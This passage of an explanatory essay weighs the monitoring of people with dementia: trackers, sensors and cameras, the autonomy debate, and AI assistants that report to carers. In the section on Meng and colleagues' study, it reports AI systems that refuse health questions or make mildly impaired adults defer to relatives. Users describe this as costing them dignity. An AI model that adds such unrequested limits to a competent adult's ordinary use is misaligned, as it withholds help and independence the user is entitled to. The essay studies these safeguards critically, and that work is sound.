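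Parents can avoid most of this dilemma by explaining their rule before anything goes wrong. Lena's mother could tell her, "I won't read your chats unless I think your life is in danger, and then I might not be able to ask first." Lena could object, or ask that her aunt do the reading. If her mother later had to look without warning, Lena would have known that this could happen, though not when.

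## Tracking devices and cameras in dementia care

Most arguments for leaving a teenager's chats alone are about the adult she will become. They don't fit Walter well, because he has been an adult for more than fifty years. Doctors, philosophers and families have argued for decades about how closely to watch people like him, and most of that debate has been about tags, sensors and cameras.

### What the devices show

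Suppose Ruth worries that Walter will get lost on the way to the paper shop. She could give him a GPS tracker to wear on his wrist or belt. Some trackers send his location all the time. Others use a geofence, a boundary that Ruth draws on a map, and send an alert only when he crosses it. *Wandering as a Sociomaterial Practice* describes how the alert often goes first to a monitoring centre, which then contacts the carer. A geofence tells Ruth nothing about where Walter goes within the boundary, whereas constant tracking could show her that he spent an hour at the betting shop.

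Trackers can also fail when buildings block the signal, indoors or in dense cities, and a lost internet connection can delay or stop an alert, according to *Anomaly Detection Technologies for Dementia Care*.

Movement sensors in the home can show whether someone is up and about. *Monitoring people with dementia* describes a British system called Just Checking, which uses small sensors in the main rooms to plot a person's day as a line on a 24-hour chart. Ruth would see that Walter was in the kitchen at three in the morning, but not what he was doing there. The chart is much like a chatbot's usage report. Care homes also use door alarms, wristbands that locate residents indoors, and mattress sensors that detect when someone gets out of bed. A camera reveals far more, including a resident undressing or crying.

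### The danger of getting lost

Between 15% and 60% of people with dementia wander, according to *Ethical perspectives on GPS tracking for people with dementia*. The range may be so wide because researchers disagree about what counts as wandering, since a walk that looks aimless to others can have a purpose for the person taking it.

Most of these walks end safely, and *Wandering as a Sociomaterial Practice* gives an estimate that about 5% lead to physical harm. But ECRI's *The Pros and Cons of Electronically Monitoring the Wandering Dementia Patient* (2013) summarises the case for tagging made by a doctor, who said that half of the people with dementia who are missing for more than 24 hours die or suffer serious injury. Both figures can be right, because carers find most people much sooner than that. Together they support using a device that shortens the search, but not for every person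 with dementia. The doctor recommended trackers only for those who get lost repeatedly, about 5% of patients.

Walking is also good for people with dementia. It is exercise and a familiar habit, and *Guiding the Ethics of Locator Devices in Dementia Care* notes that it can be meaningful to the walker even when carers don't understand why. Carers therefore now try to make wandering safer rather than stop it altogether.

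### What the trials and reviews found

The best evidence on monitoring at home comes from ATTILA, a randomised trial in England with 495 people who had dementia or similar cognitive difficulties. Researchers gave 248 of them whatever alarms, sensors and other devices a professional thought they needed. The other 247 could have only basic equipment, such as a smoke alarm, a key safe and a pendant to press for help. The trial mainly tested whether the full package would delay a move into a care home.

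The trial didn't establish that the full package delayed moves into care, though a worthwhile benefit remains possible. *Assistive technology and telecare to maintain independent living at home* reports that people with the full package moved into care at a rate 24% lower than the others (hazard ratio 0.76). But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.58 to 1.01, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 42% reduction to a 1% increase. The two groups had also differed at the start in how well they managed everyday activities. After the researchers adjusted for this, the ratio was 0.84, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.12. The trial also found no significant difference in the cost of care.

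The technology didn't clearly help carers. Davies, Brini and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of assistive technology on burden and psychological well‐being*, compared the two groups' carers after 12 and 24 weeks and found no difference in burden, anxiety or depression, even among carers who lived with the person. Many had reported only mild or moderate burden at the start, which left less room for improvement. The analysis stopped at six months because about half of the sample had dropped out by the end of the two-year trial. ATTILA also tested whole packages of technology, so its results can't isolate the effect of a tracker or a camera.

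Reviews of trackers are more positive, but they rely on weaker studies. *Feasibility and effects of using location‐tracking devices to individuals living with dementia* (Kim, Hwang and Hwang, 2025) covers ten studies in which people used a tracker for one day to three years. The users felt safer and more independent outdoors, and carers worried less about losing them. The review's summary doesn't give the size of these effects. *Telecaregiving for Dementia* also covers ten studies of tracking and reports mostly favourable opinions. Yet in the three that measured carers' stress, burden or quality of life with validated questionnaires, the tracker made no statistically significant difference. Carers in one study thought they spent less time searching, but the researchers hadn't timed the searches.

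These findings can be reconciled. A tracker could stop Ruth worrying on a Tuesday afternoon without changing her answers to a questionnaire that also covers the strain of everything else she does for Walter.

Nursing home residents under surveillance have had little say in the research on it. *Values of Stakeholders Involved in Applying Surveillance Technology for People With Dementia* (van Gaans-Riteco, Stoop and Wouters, 2025) reviewed 31 articles. Twenty covered residents' views, but in 17 of those articles someone else supplied some or all of those views. Nursing staff rated residents' safety above their experience of freedom, possibly because staff feared blame for accidents. False alarms and poor Wi-Fi added to staff workload. Some staff developed alarm fatigue and went back to relying on what they knew of each resident's routine.

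Much of what researchers know about bedroom cameras also comes from staff. A camera can reassure a resident who is afraid of falling, but some residents don't want one in their room, according to *Experiences of using surveillance cameras as a monitoring solution at nursing homes*. *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* suggests that video might be acceptable for a short time in special circumstances, such as a risk of self-harm. That would rule out leaving a camera on for years because a resident once fell.

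### Why the same tag can free one person and confine another

Julian Hughes and Stephen Louw, two British doctors, suggested in the *BMJ* in 2002 that the ethical issues of tagging people with dementia might matter more than its practical benefits. A later survey by Hughes, Louw and others, *Ethical issues and Tagging in Dementia*, found that respondents broadly agreed tagging could be a reasonable way to deal with wandering. They thought it much better than locking the doors, but worried about civil liberties, stigma and dignity.

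That comparison is fair only if someone would otherwise lock the door. Suppose Walter got lost in March and Ruth has since asked him not to go out alone. With a tracker on his wrist, he can walk to the paper shop every morning again. Frank, another invented example, lives in a care home and has always strolled down the lane to the church when he felt like it. If the home then gives every resident a wristband that sounds an alarm at the gate, and a care worker leads Frank back to his chair whenever it goes off, he has less freedom than he had before.

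How staff respond to the alarm matters just as much. *Dementia* (2009), a report by Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, compares a care worker who returns a resident to his chair with one who finds out what he wants to do and helps him do it. When Frank's alarm sounds, staff could fetch his coat and help him go out. *Social Innovation Toward a Meaningful Everyday Life for Nursing Home Residents* describes homes that have few fences and use GPS so that residents who find walking calming can go out without staff following them.

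A short-staffed home may still prefer that Frank stay in his chair. In 2010, Niemeijer and colleagues reviewed 79 papers on surveillance in residential care and found that the ethical debate was sharpest where the institution's interests conflicted with the resident's. Managers can describe almost any restriction as a safety measure, so families should ask what a resident could do before he got the wristband and what he can do now.

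The freer choice is sometimes also the more dangerous one. The phrase "dignity of risk" comes from the American writer Robert Perske, who argued in 1972 that people who shield disabled adults from every hazard also deny them an ordinary life. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics similarly wants dementia care providers to replace the "risk assessment" with a "risk-benefit assessment", because a form that lists only dangers will nearly always favour staying indoors. A risk-benefit assessment of Walter's walk would list traffic and cold weather, but also the exercise, the chat with the shopkeeper and the harm of sitting bored at home.

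One carer told the Council about a mother who insisted on cooking for herself. After finding burnt pans, the carer wanted to switch off the cooker and pretend it was broken. An independent assessor concluded that the mother's sense of achievement outweighed the danger, provided the kitchen had smoke detectors. Monitoring, like the detectors, can make a risk small enough to accept. But dignity of risk does not excuse neglect. A home that let Frank wander out on a freezing night without a coat could not defend itself by citing his independence.

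### Whose wishes count

Helen, also invented, is an 83-year-old former headteacher who lives in a nursing home. She used to take phone calls in another room and keep her letters in a locked drawer. After she falls twice, her son has a camera installed in her bedroom. Staff explain it to her, and she nods, then forgets. A month later, she undresses in front of the camera without looking at it.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would want to know whether Helen had ever made a decision about this. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) argues that we should respect people's choices, even ones that are bad for them, because autonomy lets people shape their lives by their own values. He thinks the common explanation, that people usually know their own interests best, can't be the whole reason, because we also let people smoke when they agree that they would be better off stopping.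 In his view, someone with serious dementia has lost the general ability to shape her life by her values, so her earlier decisions about this stage of her life keep an authority that her present choices lack. He calls this "precedent autonomy".

In Dworkin's example, a Jehovah's Witness signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he is in his right mind when he begs, he has changed his decision and doctors should give him the blood. But if an accident has deranged him, he can no longer change it, and a transfusion would violate his autonomy. Dworkin accepts the harsh result that respecting autonomy can mean refusing treatment to a patient with dementia who pleads to live, though he grants there may be other reasons to treat her.

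If Helen wrote at 70 that she never wanted a camera in her bedroom, even if dementia stopped her from minding, her son must take it down under Dworkin's argument. If she wrote nothing, habits such as locking her drawer would matter only as evidence of what is in her best interests. Dworkin insists on an actual past decision, made with the situation in mind, because otherwise other people would be constructing a life for her. He admits that most people with dementia have made no such decision, and very few can have made one about cameras.

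Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, puts more weight on the person with dementia as they are now. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that carers should sometimes disregard instructions to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy life and take part in it. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she adds that society has a duty to protect the interests of people living with disabilities. People also know little about a future illness when they write instructions for it, and the illness may change what they care about.

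On this view, Helen's son should ask what the camera does for her today. If it brings help quickly when she falls, and lets her sleep because staff no longer open the door every two hours, her old dislike of being watched may not be reason enough to remove it. *Remaining True to Ourselves* quotes a blunter claim, that it is "nonsense" to think privacy affects the well-being of many severely impaired patients. That goes too far because a care worker could laugh at the footage or share it whether or not Helen ever noticed the camera. Dresser's argument is also stronger in its original setting, because a doctor who overrides an instruction may give a contented patient years of life, while a camera offers Helen much less.

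In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska disputes Dworkin's assumption that people with dementia can no longer form "critical interests", which are convictions about what makes a life good rather than merely pleasant. She argues that people can value something without having a view of their life as a whole, though valuing is still more than wanting. Helen loses nothing if her wish for a biscuit passes, but if she values her modesty, she would think it a mistake to stop caring about it.

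Helen may have forgotten the school and still be mortified when a stranger walks in while she is washing. In that case she still values privacy but hasn't connected it with the camera on the shelf. Her son could show her the live picture on his phone. If she pulls her cardigan closed, he should take the camera down. If she laughs and waves, she may like knowing that he is there. He should try more than once, because she may react differently in the evening. A blank look would be inconclusive, because she could be indifferent to the camera without valuing what it provides.

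The Nuffield Council on Bioethics thinks neither a person's past wishes nor their present ones should automatically take priority. It discusses Mrs A, who once said that she would want no life-prolonging treatment if she developed dementia. Now that she has it, she happily reads random pages of a detective story and draws the same picture again and again. She gets a chest infection, and someone must decide whether to give her antibiotics. At an event the Council held for members of the public, this was the only subject on which participants could not find a compromise. The Council suggests weighing how important the matter is, how much distress or pleasure it causes now, and whether the person's values have really changed or the difference is due to fear or illness.

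Helen's camera does badly on that test. Privacy was central to her life, she doesn't appear to enjoy being filmed, and she may seem to consent only because she hasn't noticed the camera. A mattress sensor could alert staff when she gets out of bed, without showing her undressed. Her son should probably choose the sensor even if he agrees with Dresser, because it would give Helen most of the protection and intrude much less on her privacy.

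### How watching a parent differs from watching a child

Ruth is better informed about her father's wishes than Sam's parents are about what Sam will think, at 30, of their reading his chats with a toy. They can only guess, while she has decades of evidence about her father and can ask his friends whether he would have hated being followed. Still, her memory of him may be biased toward whatever would make him easiest to look after.

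Walter also has an adult's rights. *A balancing act* points out that people with dementia keep the right to go missing, which nobody would claim for a 9-year-old. In *Implications of Public Disclosure of Personal Information in a Mobile Alert App*, a person with dementia who had once been lost asked what would happen if someone "just wanted to be alone for a few days". Another thought privacy shouldn't be an issue once a person was missing. Ruth can't tell from her father's diagnosis which of them he would agree with.

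She should ask him while he can still answer, and keep asking. Liougas and Grigorovich (2025) suggest that residents and families discuss what a tracking bracelet will collect, who will see it, how it will improve care and whether that is worth the loss of privacy. When capacity is borderline, as Walter's may be by evening, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommends joint decisions with trusted relatives, if the person wants them. Device developers quoted in *Supporting safe walking and managing missing incidents in dementia* give another reason to start early: some people with dementia want to get used to a tracker before their memory worsens.

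A relative's consent to a tracking device shouldn't be treated as permanent, because a person who can't explain an objection can still show it, for example by pulling at the strap. Impact Ethics' *Ethical Considerations for Using Tracking Technology in Dementia Care* (2026) describes the case of Robert Jenkins, whose daughter consented to a location tracker for him. Staff took her consent as permanent. When he showed clear signs of distress, they treated it as a failure to comply rather than a reason to discuss the tracker with him and his daughter again.

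If Lena's parents watch her too closely, she can complain about it at 18 and leave. Walter is unlikely to outgrow supervision and may never be able to hold Ruth to account for it, so a camera she puts up after one bad week could stay for the rest of his life. She should set a date to take it down, and keep it up past then only if she can name a danger that still exists. Decline can remove a reason for monitoring as well as add one. For example, a person who can no longer walk unaided doesn't need a geofence.

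The person monitoring someone with dementia is often a spouse or grown-up child, who has needs too. About 39% of the people in the ATTILA trial lived with a spouse or partner. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics counts a carer's interests as a legitimate consideration, for instance when the carer would otherwise have to search the streets at night. But a wife who tracks her husband is monitoring someone who was her equal for decades, and a daughter who tracks her father may stand to inherit his savings. Relatives also tend to be cautious. The Council cites evidence that people who decide whether someone else should take part in research are more protective than that person would have been. It also describes American research in which people with early dementia were angry at what they saw as excessive and demeaning attempts to control them.

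Refusing monitoring may not be realistic in a nursing home. Some homes put sensors in every room or monitor everyone who doesn't opt out, according to *Algorithmic harms and digital ageism in the use of surveillance technologies*. A family that has struggled to find a place can hardly turn it down because of a sensor.

### When the record is a conversation

People with dementia and their carers distinguish between recording where someone is and recording how they feel. In *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, researchers asked them about a GPS bracelet and a camera that recognises emotions. They thought the bracelet could make people more independent, although it would reduce their privacy. Some found the camera disempowering and wanted to be free to express negative feelings. A conversation reveals more than a face does, because it can include the reason for a feeling and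 the name of the person who caused it.

A geofence protects Walter's privacy because Ruth can draw the boundary in advance and learn nothing until he crosses it. She can't set a similar boundary for a conversation, because "I want to go home" might mean that Walter is lost, unhappy, or thinking of his childhood home. Software or a person has to interpret the sentence before anyone can decide whether Ruth should see it.

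A tracker's report is also easy to check, since Ruth can go to the place on the map and see if Walter is there. If he tells his assistant that Ruth has taken his money, she can't treat that as fact. It may be a symptom, or it may be true, in which case she above all should not control the record. Yesterday's location is of little use in finding Walter today, so the company could delete it within days. But a year of conversations would show how his memory had failed, and relatives might use that in a dispute over his will.

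The tracker never gives Walter advice, either, so the debate about tags has no equivalent of checking the assistant's answers.

However, the best argument for tagging, that a tracker can replace a locked door, may not apply to reading conversations. Walter can keep walking to the shop while Ruth knows where he is, but he may stop confiding in his assistant if he knows that she reads what he says. Letting her see the conversations about money would leave him freer if she would otherwise have to take away his phone because he keeps asking the assistant how to send money to strangers. If he would have kept the phone anyway, he would only lose privacy.

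## AI assistants for people with cognitive impairment and what their carers see

ElliQ is a voice-operated tabletop robot for people over 60 who live alone or spend most of the day alone. It starts conversations, reminds its owner to take medication and asks how they feel. Its maker, Intuition Robotics, offers an app that passes some of the answers to a relative.

### What ElliQ sends to a relative

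Suppose Walter had an ElliQ robot and made Ruth his primary contact. According to ElliQ's page for contacts, she would get "health and wellness updates", such as how he slept and how he was feeling. According to Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Connect*, she could also check whether he had taken his medicine and suggest reminders, which Walter would have to approve. The Robot Report's *Intuition Robotics launches ElliQ Caregiver Solution for remote home care* (2025) describes alerts about significant changes in health or behaviour, and care goals that a relative sets and the robot encourages.

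The advertised features do not include a transcript. If Walter told the robot that his knee hurt and it gave him bad advice, Ruth might hear about the knee but not the advice. Like a parent reading Meta's topic report, she could not use the updates to check what the AI said.

Walter could refuse all this. Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ, promises in its FAQ to share information with relatives or carers only if the user explicitly tells the robot to. Its *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025) makes an exception for emergencies, when the company may share personal information without telling the user. Users can withdraw their consent to data use at any time by notifying customer support, but this is little help to those who have forgotten that they consented.

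The robot's friendliness makes users more likely to forget that it shares what they say. In a brochure for health organisations, ElliQ's maker advertises "daily conversational monitoring" of pain, sleep and mood. It says many users treat the robot much like a close friend, therapist or relative, and that this trust "enables honest reporting". That is plausible, and honest reports could help a doctor. But months after agreeing to updates, Walter might have forgotten about them and tell the robot about a fall he has hidden from Ruth. To avoid passing this on without his knowledge, the robot could ask "Shall I tell Ruth?" before it shares anything new.

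Intuition Robotics says it did not design its ElliQ robot for people with severe cognitive impairment. The robot's consent rules therefore suit people who can still give an instruction, but an owner's condition may worsen long after they get the robot.

### Reading with the user's password

If a voice assistant or chatbot keeps a history, a relative can read all of it without a carer's app by signing in as the user. A relative who set up the account may already have access. Ruth knows Walter's password because she fixes his phone. She could read months of his questions, and he would get no notice and have no way to tell her visits from his own.

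Walter gave Ruth the password so that she could fix things, but that doesn't mean he agreed to let her read his conversations. Makers could give helpers their own login that opens the settings but not the history. Ruth could then fix the volume without seeing what Walter asked about his bladder.

### How oversight feels at each stage

Other systems bring in a relative before the user can act. Meng and colleagues studied 22 people with mild impairment, 12 with moderate and 11 with severe, and found five ways AI systems supported or restricted them.

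| Mechanism | What one user described |
|---|---|
| AI capability constraint | When he asked if his dizziness was serious, the system said there could be many causes and told him to contact a doctor |
| Human oversight embedding | An app would not let him change a reminder without scanning a second person's face |
| Cognitive engagement maintenance | When he could not find his medicine, the system asked whether he had opened a particular drawer the day before |
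| Human–AI relationship regulation | The system sometimes stopped chatting and told him to do something else |
| Risk transparency and control | The system warned him that it was recording |

The warning in the last row changed what that man said. He told the interviewers, "I don't dare to say everything." He was talking about recording in general, not about a relative reading the record, but his remark supports the worry that Walter would confide less if he knew Ruth was reading.

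Human oversight took several forms. Some health apps sent abnormal readings straight to a carer. One system told a 70-year-old man with mild impairment to show its answer to his daughter, because he shouldn't decide alone. He handed her the phone, and she read the answer and told him what to do.

He did not complain about it, but other people with mild impairment did. A 67-year-old objected that the system sent him to his family over things he could decide himself: "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." A 66-year-old woman said that tasks she could once do alone now took many steps and involved other people. Almost everyone with mild impairment said the safeguards conflicted in some way with their independence or with ease of use.

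Many people with moderate impairment felt the same, but some had come to accept the limits. A 69-year-old man said he would once have been "quite angry" at getting so little information. Now that he could feel himself slowing down, he said the amount was "just right for me". He was describing the system's limited answers, not his family's involvement, so he may feel differently about oversight.

At the severe stage, the accounts come only from carers. One relative said the woman he cared for "just does whatever she's told". Another described pressing the buttons for a man who then followed the instructions. Doctors valued human involvement because it made someone accountable. For people who can't follow the steps, human help may also be the only way to use the system.

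### When nobody objects any more

Complaints about the safeguards almost disappear at the severe stage, and Meng and colleagues offer several explanations other than satisfaction. People with severe impairment used AI less, often only when a problem came up, so they had fewer occasions to be annoyed. They also wanted simpler help from it, such as a reminder instead of an explanation. Carers had taken over the tiring steps. Some may have got used to the limits, and others may no longer have been able to recognise a restriction or say that they minded it.

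Walter may be silent because he has got used to Ruth approving his reminders, or because he still minds but can't find the words. In the first case she can carry on, but in the second she should look for a less intrusive arrangement.

The study's data can't separate these cases, because a doctor or relative spoke for all 11 people with severe impairment and for three of those with moderate impairment. Doctors spoke for five of the 11, whom they saw mainly in clinics. The researchers discarded or reworded carers' claims about what patients felt inside. That was sensible, but it left no direct evidence of how people with severe impairment experienced oversight. The carers who spoke for them often also made decisions for them. A son who has chosen his father's settings, for example, may not notice that his father resents them.

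The study also interviewed different people at each stage, at a single point in time, so it can't show that the 67-year-old who demanded his dignity will stop demanding it as his condition worsens. Researchers would have to follow the same people for several years to find out.

A company that judges its product by carers' satisfaction could therefore get its best scores when users have stopped taking part. Meng and colleagues suggest also measuring how often users start an interaction themselves and how often they question or change the AI's suggestions. Ruth can watch for similar signs at home. If Walter used to argue with the assistant and now only obeys it, she should find out why before taking the change as a good sign.

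### Couples who meant to decide together

Since objections fade, families should settle the rules while the person can still argue about them. For *The Illusion of Choice in Discussing Cybersecurity Safeguards* (2020), Mentis, Madjaroff and colleagues interviewed ten married couples near Baltimore, three months to two years after one partner was diagnosed with mild cognitive impairment. The carers said they always consulted their partners on important matters, but the researchers found no online safeguard that a couple had chosen together.

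The carers usually acted alone after something had gone wrong. One husband tidied his wife's computer so that it showed only the programs he had seen her use. He also set a daily alarm, but every morning she asked him what it was. Another couple moved all their email to a shared address after the husband began having trouble with the buttons. They now read it together, which keeps him involved but gives his wife access to every message.

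Mentis and colleagues blame this partly on a lack of choices. Couples could wait to see if the problem happened again, or the impaired partner could stop the activity, and there was little to discuss in between. One husband spent about six months phoning Amazon because his wife kept buying things by accident on her Kindle, which she used for jigsaw puzzles. Blocking purchases also blocked the free puzzles, so he ended up typing in a password whenever she wanted one. This let her keep her hobby, but few carers would have had the patience to do it.

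*Upside and Downside Risk in Online Security for Older Adults*, an earlier study by Mentis, Madjaroff and Massey, found more variety in what carers did. Some hovered while their partner was online, some allowed only certain applications, some took over email or Facebook, and some only checked afterwards that a booking was right. All of this help takes a carer's time, and software could make some of it easier.

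A log is one possible middle option. McDonald, Massey and Mentis (2020) asked seven couples to think aloud as they chose safety settings in a mock-up, and concluded that logs could reinforce autonomy, particularly where the couple shared assets. A wife who can check a purchase afterwards has less reason to forbid it beforehand. The same argument supports the tracker that replaces a locked door. It works best for actions such as payments, where a log shows what happened to the couple's money without also showing what Walter is afraid of, as a log of his conversations would.

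The ten couples had been together for about 25 years on average before the decline began, and the researchers interviewed the partners together. A person who depends on their spouse may not criticise a safeguard in front of them. The study also leaves out adult children, who may not have a spouse's habit of deciding things jointly. *Technologies for Caregiving and Aging in Place* (Berridge, 2024) describes research in which older parents and their adult children sometimes disagreed about trackers, sensors and cameras. Whenever they disagreed, the child favoured the technology. All the children also underestimated how well their parents could understand it.

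### Writing the choice down early

Let's Talk Tech, a web application from the University of Washington, helps families discuss technology use in dementia care before a crisis. Berridge, Turner and colleagues designed it for a person with early Alzheimer's disease and their main carer to complete together, without a professional (*Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care*, 2022). It covers location tracking, activity sensors, web cameras and companion robots that use AI.

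The application explains what each technology does, describes its main benefits and risks, and prompts the two people to discuss how they feel about it. The person with Alzheimer's then records whether they would want it, refuse it or accept it on certain conditions. They can also choose an alternative, so accepting the device is not the only way to get help. At the end, the application produces a summary that they can reopen and change later.

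Twenty-nine of the 33 pairs who enrolled in a pilot study completed it. Most found the application clear and balanced, and the carers became better at predicting the other person's preferences. But the study had no comparison group, and all but one of the pairs were couples. The pilot also can't show whether carers will follow the recorded wishes years later, when doing so may be inconvenient.

The answers themselves are useful to designers. Berridge reports these from the 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease:

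| What they wanted | Yes | Unsure | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know if someone is using technology to monitor them | 27 | 0 | 1 |
| To stop using a technology if it makes them uncomfortable | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| To pause a technology at home when they want privacy | 25 | 4 | 0 |
| To be asked again later, in case their feelings change | 21 | 3 | 5 |

One person did not answer the first question. The "no" answers to the last question matter too, because some people may be upset by having the same conversation about their decline every few months. Walter could decide how often he wants Ruth to raise it.

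For an AI assistant, the form would need more detail than "companion robot: yes". Walter might let Ruth see his questions about medicine but not those about his late wife. He might accept a summary but refuse a transcript, or let her read new conversations but not old ones. Before choosing, he should see sample reports based on invented conversations, because it is hard to judge how much a summary reveals without reading one about something as private as incontinence.

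Walter should also decide who gets a copy of his choices. In a later study of 15 pairs, *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2025), ten carers wanted to share the document with family and eight with clinicians. Thirty of the 32 clinicians who looked at a sample said they would want one for their patients. A copy in the doctor's files would make it harder for a relative to claim that Walter had agreed to something he had refused.

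### A contact the user chooses

OpenAI's Trusted Contact gives adult users much more control than ChatGPT's alerts give teenagers. OpenAI introduced it in May 2026 for adults who might talk to ChatGPT about harming themselves. The user nominates one adult, such as a friend, relative or carer. That person gets an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it.

When ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, it also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests how to begin. As with the self-harm alerts for teenagers, trained staff review the case, and any message to the contact is short and leaves out the chat. The user can remove or replace the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw too. heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* notes that the feature works only on personal accounts.

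Walter could set this up today, but it would not help with his savings or his pills, since it covers only self-harm. Extending it to those subjects would be hard, because a man who asks about the white pill every morning may just be careful. To assess whether his sixth question of the day is worrying, the system would need a record of what he normally asks, and probably of whether he has already taken the pill.

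The warning would have to change too. A competent adult who reads that OpenAI may notify someone can phone that person, explain or object. Walter may not understand the message, or may forget it before the review ends. One man in Meng and colleagues' study was uneasy when a system told him it was recording, because he did not know what that meant. The assistant could name Walter's daughter and give a plain reason, "I'm worried about this payment, so I'd like to tell Ruth," and repeat it when he comes back.

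Walter would also need more than one contact. Ruth could be ill or on a plane, and a wife his own age might develop dementia herself. If a sole contact withdraws, a competent user can choose another, but Walter may be unable to by then, so he should name a successor at the start. Suppose he picks Denis, a friend of forty years who has no part in his finances.

### Who may switch it off

Under OpenAI's rules, Walter could remove Ruth whenever he liked. That is the right rule for a competent adult, and it protects Walter if Ruth becomes controlling. But a fraudster on the phone could tell him to remove her before he makes the transfer. He might also remove her after an argument on a bad evening and not remember doing so the next day.

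Giving Ruth the switch would prevent this, but she would go from a contact Walter chose to a supervisor he can't dismiss. A better arrangement would let him shut her out immediately and send serious alerts to Denis for the next two days. On another morning, the assistant would ask Walter whether he still wants to remove her. A fraudster would then have to get rid of two people, and Walter wouldn't have to put up with Ruth while he waits. A fraudster patient enough to coach him through both steps could still succeed.

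The decision is harder once Walter can no longer understand what the switch does. While he still could, he might have written, "Keep the alerts about my savings on, even if I tell you to turn them off." People disagree about how far an old instruction should override a present refusal, as they do with Helen's camera. There is good reason to follow this one, because he wrote it for exactly this situation and the alerts reveal little. A general instruction to let Ruth read everything would be a much weaker reason to ignore him if he repeatedly tells her to stop, and she can protect his savings without the transcript.

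Someone also has to decide when Walter has reached that point. Meng and colleagues suggest that systems could adjust their safeguards using signs such as slower responses or changed patterns of use, together with clinical assessments. An assistant might reasonably respond to such signs by using shorter sentences, but it shouldn't give Ruth more access, because Walter may be answering slowly because he is tired or has sore hands. A clinician who talks to him about this particular decision can judge much better. Ruth should be able to reduce her access or resign, but increasing her access should require the agreement of someone who does not benefit from the increase.

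### When the reader is after the money

Some relatives could use a full transcript to exploit the user. Suppose Walter has a son, Martin, who has been borrowing from him without repaying him and who volunteers to "keep an eye on the computer". Martin could learn from the transcript which bank Walter uses, when Ruth is away, and how much Walter remembers of their last conversation about money. If Walter asked the assistant, "Why is there £400 missing?", Martin would know to invent an explanation. If Walter asked how to change his will, Martin could talk to him before the solicitor did.

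There is little evidence on how often relatives misuse monitoring in this way. Berridge reports an informal 2021 survey of people who investigate abuse and neglect of vulnerable adults in Washington State. Of the 41 who answered, 12 had worried that someone might be using monitoring for "nefarious purposes", such as control over the person. Seven had worried about a relative or guardian covering up or obstructing a device, which suggests that some relatives fear being recorded themselves. Thirty-six had worried that their own visits might not be private. These figures count investigators who had a worry, not confirmed cases, and the survey was mostly about cameras and sensors.

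The last concern applies to a conversation log. If an investigator asks Walter about Martin while the assistant is listening, or Walter tells the assistant about the visit afterwards, Martin may be able to read the log that evening.

Alerts can also reach the wrong person. If Martin is the only contact and the assistant detects that Walter is about to transfer his savings to Martin, the alert will go to Martin. A system with two contacts could send any complaint about one of them to the other. But software will often fail to identify who "my boy" is, or whether "he's had my card again" refers to the son or the neighbour. When an alert concerns money and someone Walter knows, the safer default would be to send it only to Denis, who has no access to the accounts, because sending it to everyone could warn anyone who was stealing from Walter.

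Denis would then need to check the accusation, because it may come from Walter's illness. He could visit Walter alone and help him look at a bank statement, which would show whether £400 had gone and where. He shouldn't start by reading the rest of the conversations. If the statement supports the accusation, or if someone prevents Denis from seeing Walter alone, he should contact the bank and the local service that protects vulnerable adults.

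Separating the tasks would prevent some abuse. Whoever manages Walter's money should not be the only person who can read or delete what he says about it. Many families can't arrange this, because one daughter does everything and has no one like Denis to share the work. For them, limited access is the main protection. A dishonest relative can exploit a year of transcripts far more than an alert that Walter may be about to send money to a stranger. But an honest daughter also sees less, and may miss the early signs of a fraud that doesn't trigger an alert.

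### Walter's assistant at three stages

Suppose Walter and Ruth make an agreement this spring, with Denis present. The stages below are simplified, because his abilities will vary from day to day and from decision to decision.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Walter uses the assistant | Open questions about health, money and the news | Short questions about medicine and appointments | Reminders and music, usually with a carer nearby |
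| What Ruth sees | What he chooses to send her, and alerts about a likely fraud | Also flagged excerpts about medicine and money, with the assistant's replies | The assistant's recent reminders and replies, and excerpts that suggest pain or distress |
| What Denis sees | A copy of the agreement | Also complaints about Ruth or Martin, and a record of what Ruth opened | The same |
| Who agreed | Walter, after a week's trial | Walter in advance, and again in simple words on a good morning | Walter in advance, with Denis and a clinician checking that it still suits him |
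| When they review it | Every six months, or when he asks | Every three months, and after any objection | Every three months, and at any sign that he dislikes it |

At the mild stage, Walter asks about the letter that tells him to move his savings. The assistant tells him it looks like fraud, advises him to ring his bank on the number on his card, and offers to send the letter to Ruth. If he says no, the assistant doesn't tell her. If he then asks how to make the transfer, the assistant tells him it will alert her. He may be annoyed, but he agreed to this rule and can still change it.

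Two years later, he can't remember taking the white pill and asks whether he can take it again. Ruth receives his question and the assistant's answer, so she can check the pillbox and find out whether the answer was safe. She does not see the conversation about his wife that came just before. When she reminds him of the agreement, he says he doesn't want her "poking about". They agree to try a month where she sees only the excerpts about medicine and the fraud alerts stay on. If he misses no doses and nobody gains access to his savings, she has no good reason to see more again.

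By the severe stage, Walter says little to the assistant but now does what it tells him, so a reminder to take a tablet that his doctor has stopped could hurt him. Ruth therefore needs to check closely what the assistant tells him, and she can do most of that without reading anything he has said. She has little reason to open his old conversations, and Martin, who may soon be arguing with her over the will, should not be able to open them.

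One afternoon Walter turns the device to face the wall. He may dislike the voice, the light or the feeling that someone is listening, and he can't explain which. The next morning Ruth turns it back once to see what he does. If he turns it away again, she should unplug it and ask a carer to give him his reminders in person.

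## What the law lets guardians see

The company that stores Walter's conversations does not have to follow any agreement he makes with Ruth. The law determines whether the company must show her the text, may show it, or must refuse. Most of the rules are older than chatbots, and the chatbot laws of 2026 give powers to parents but not to the relatives of impaired adults.

### American children under 13

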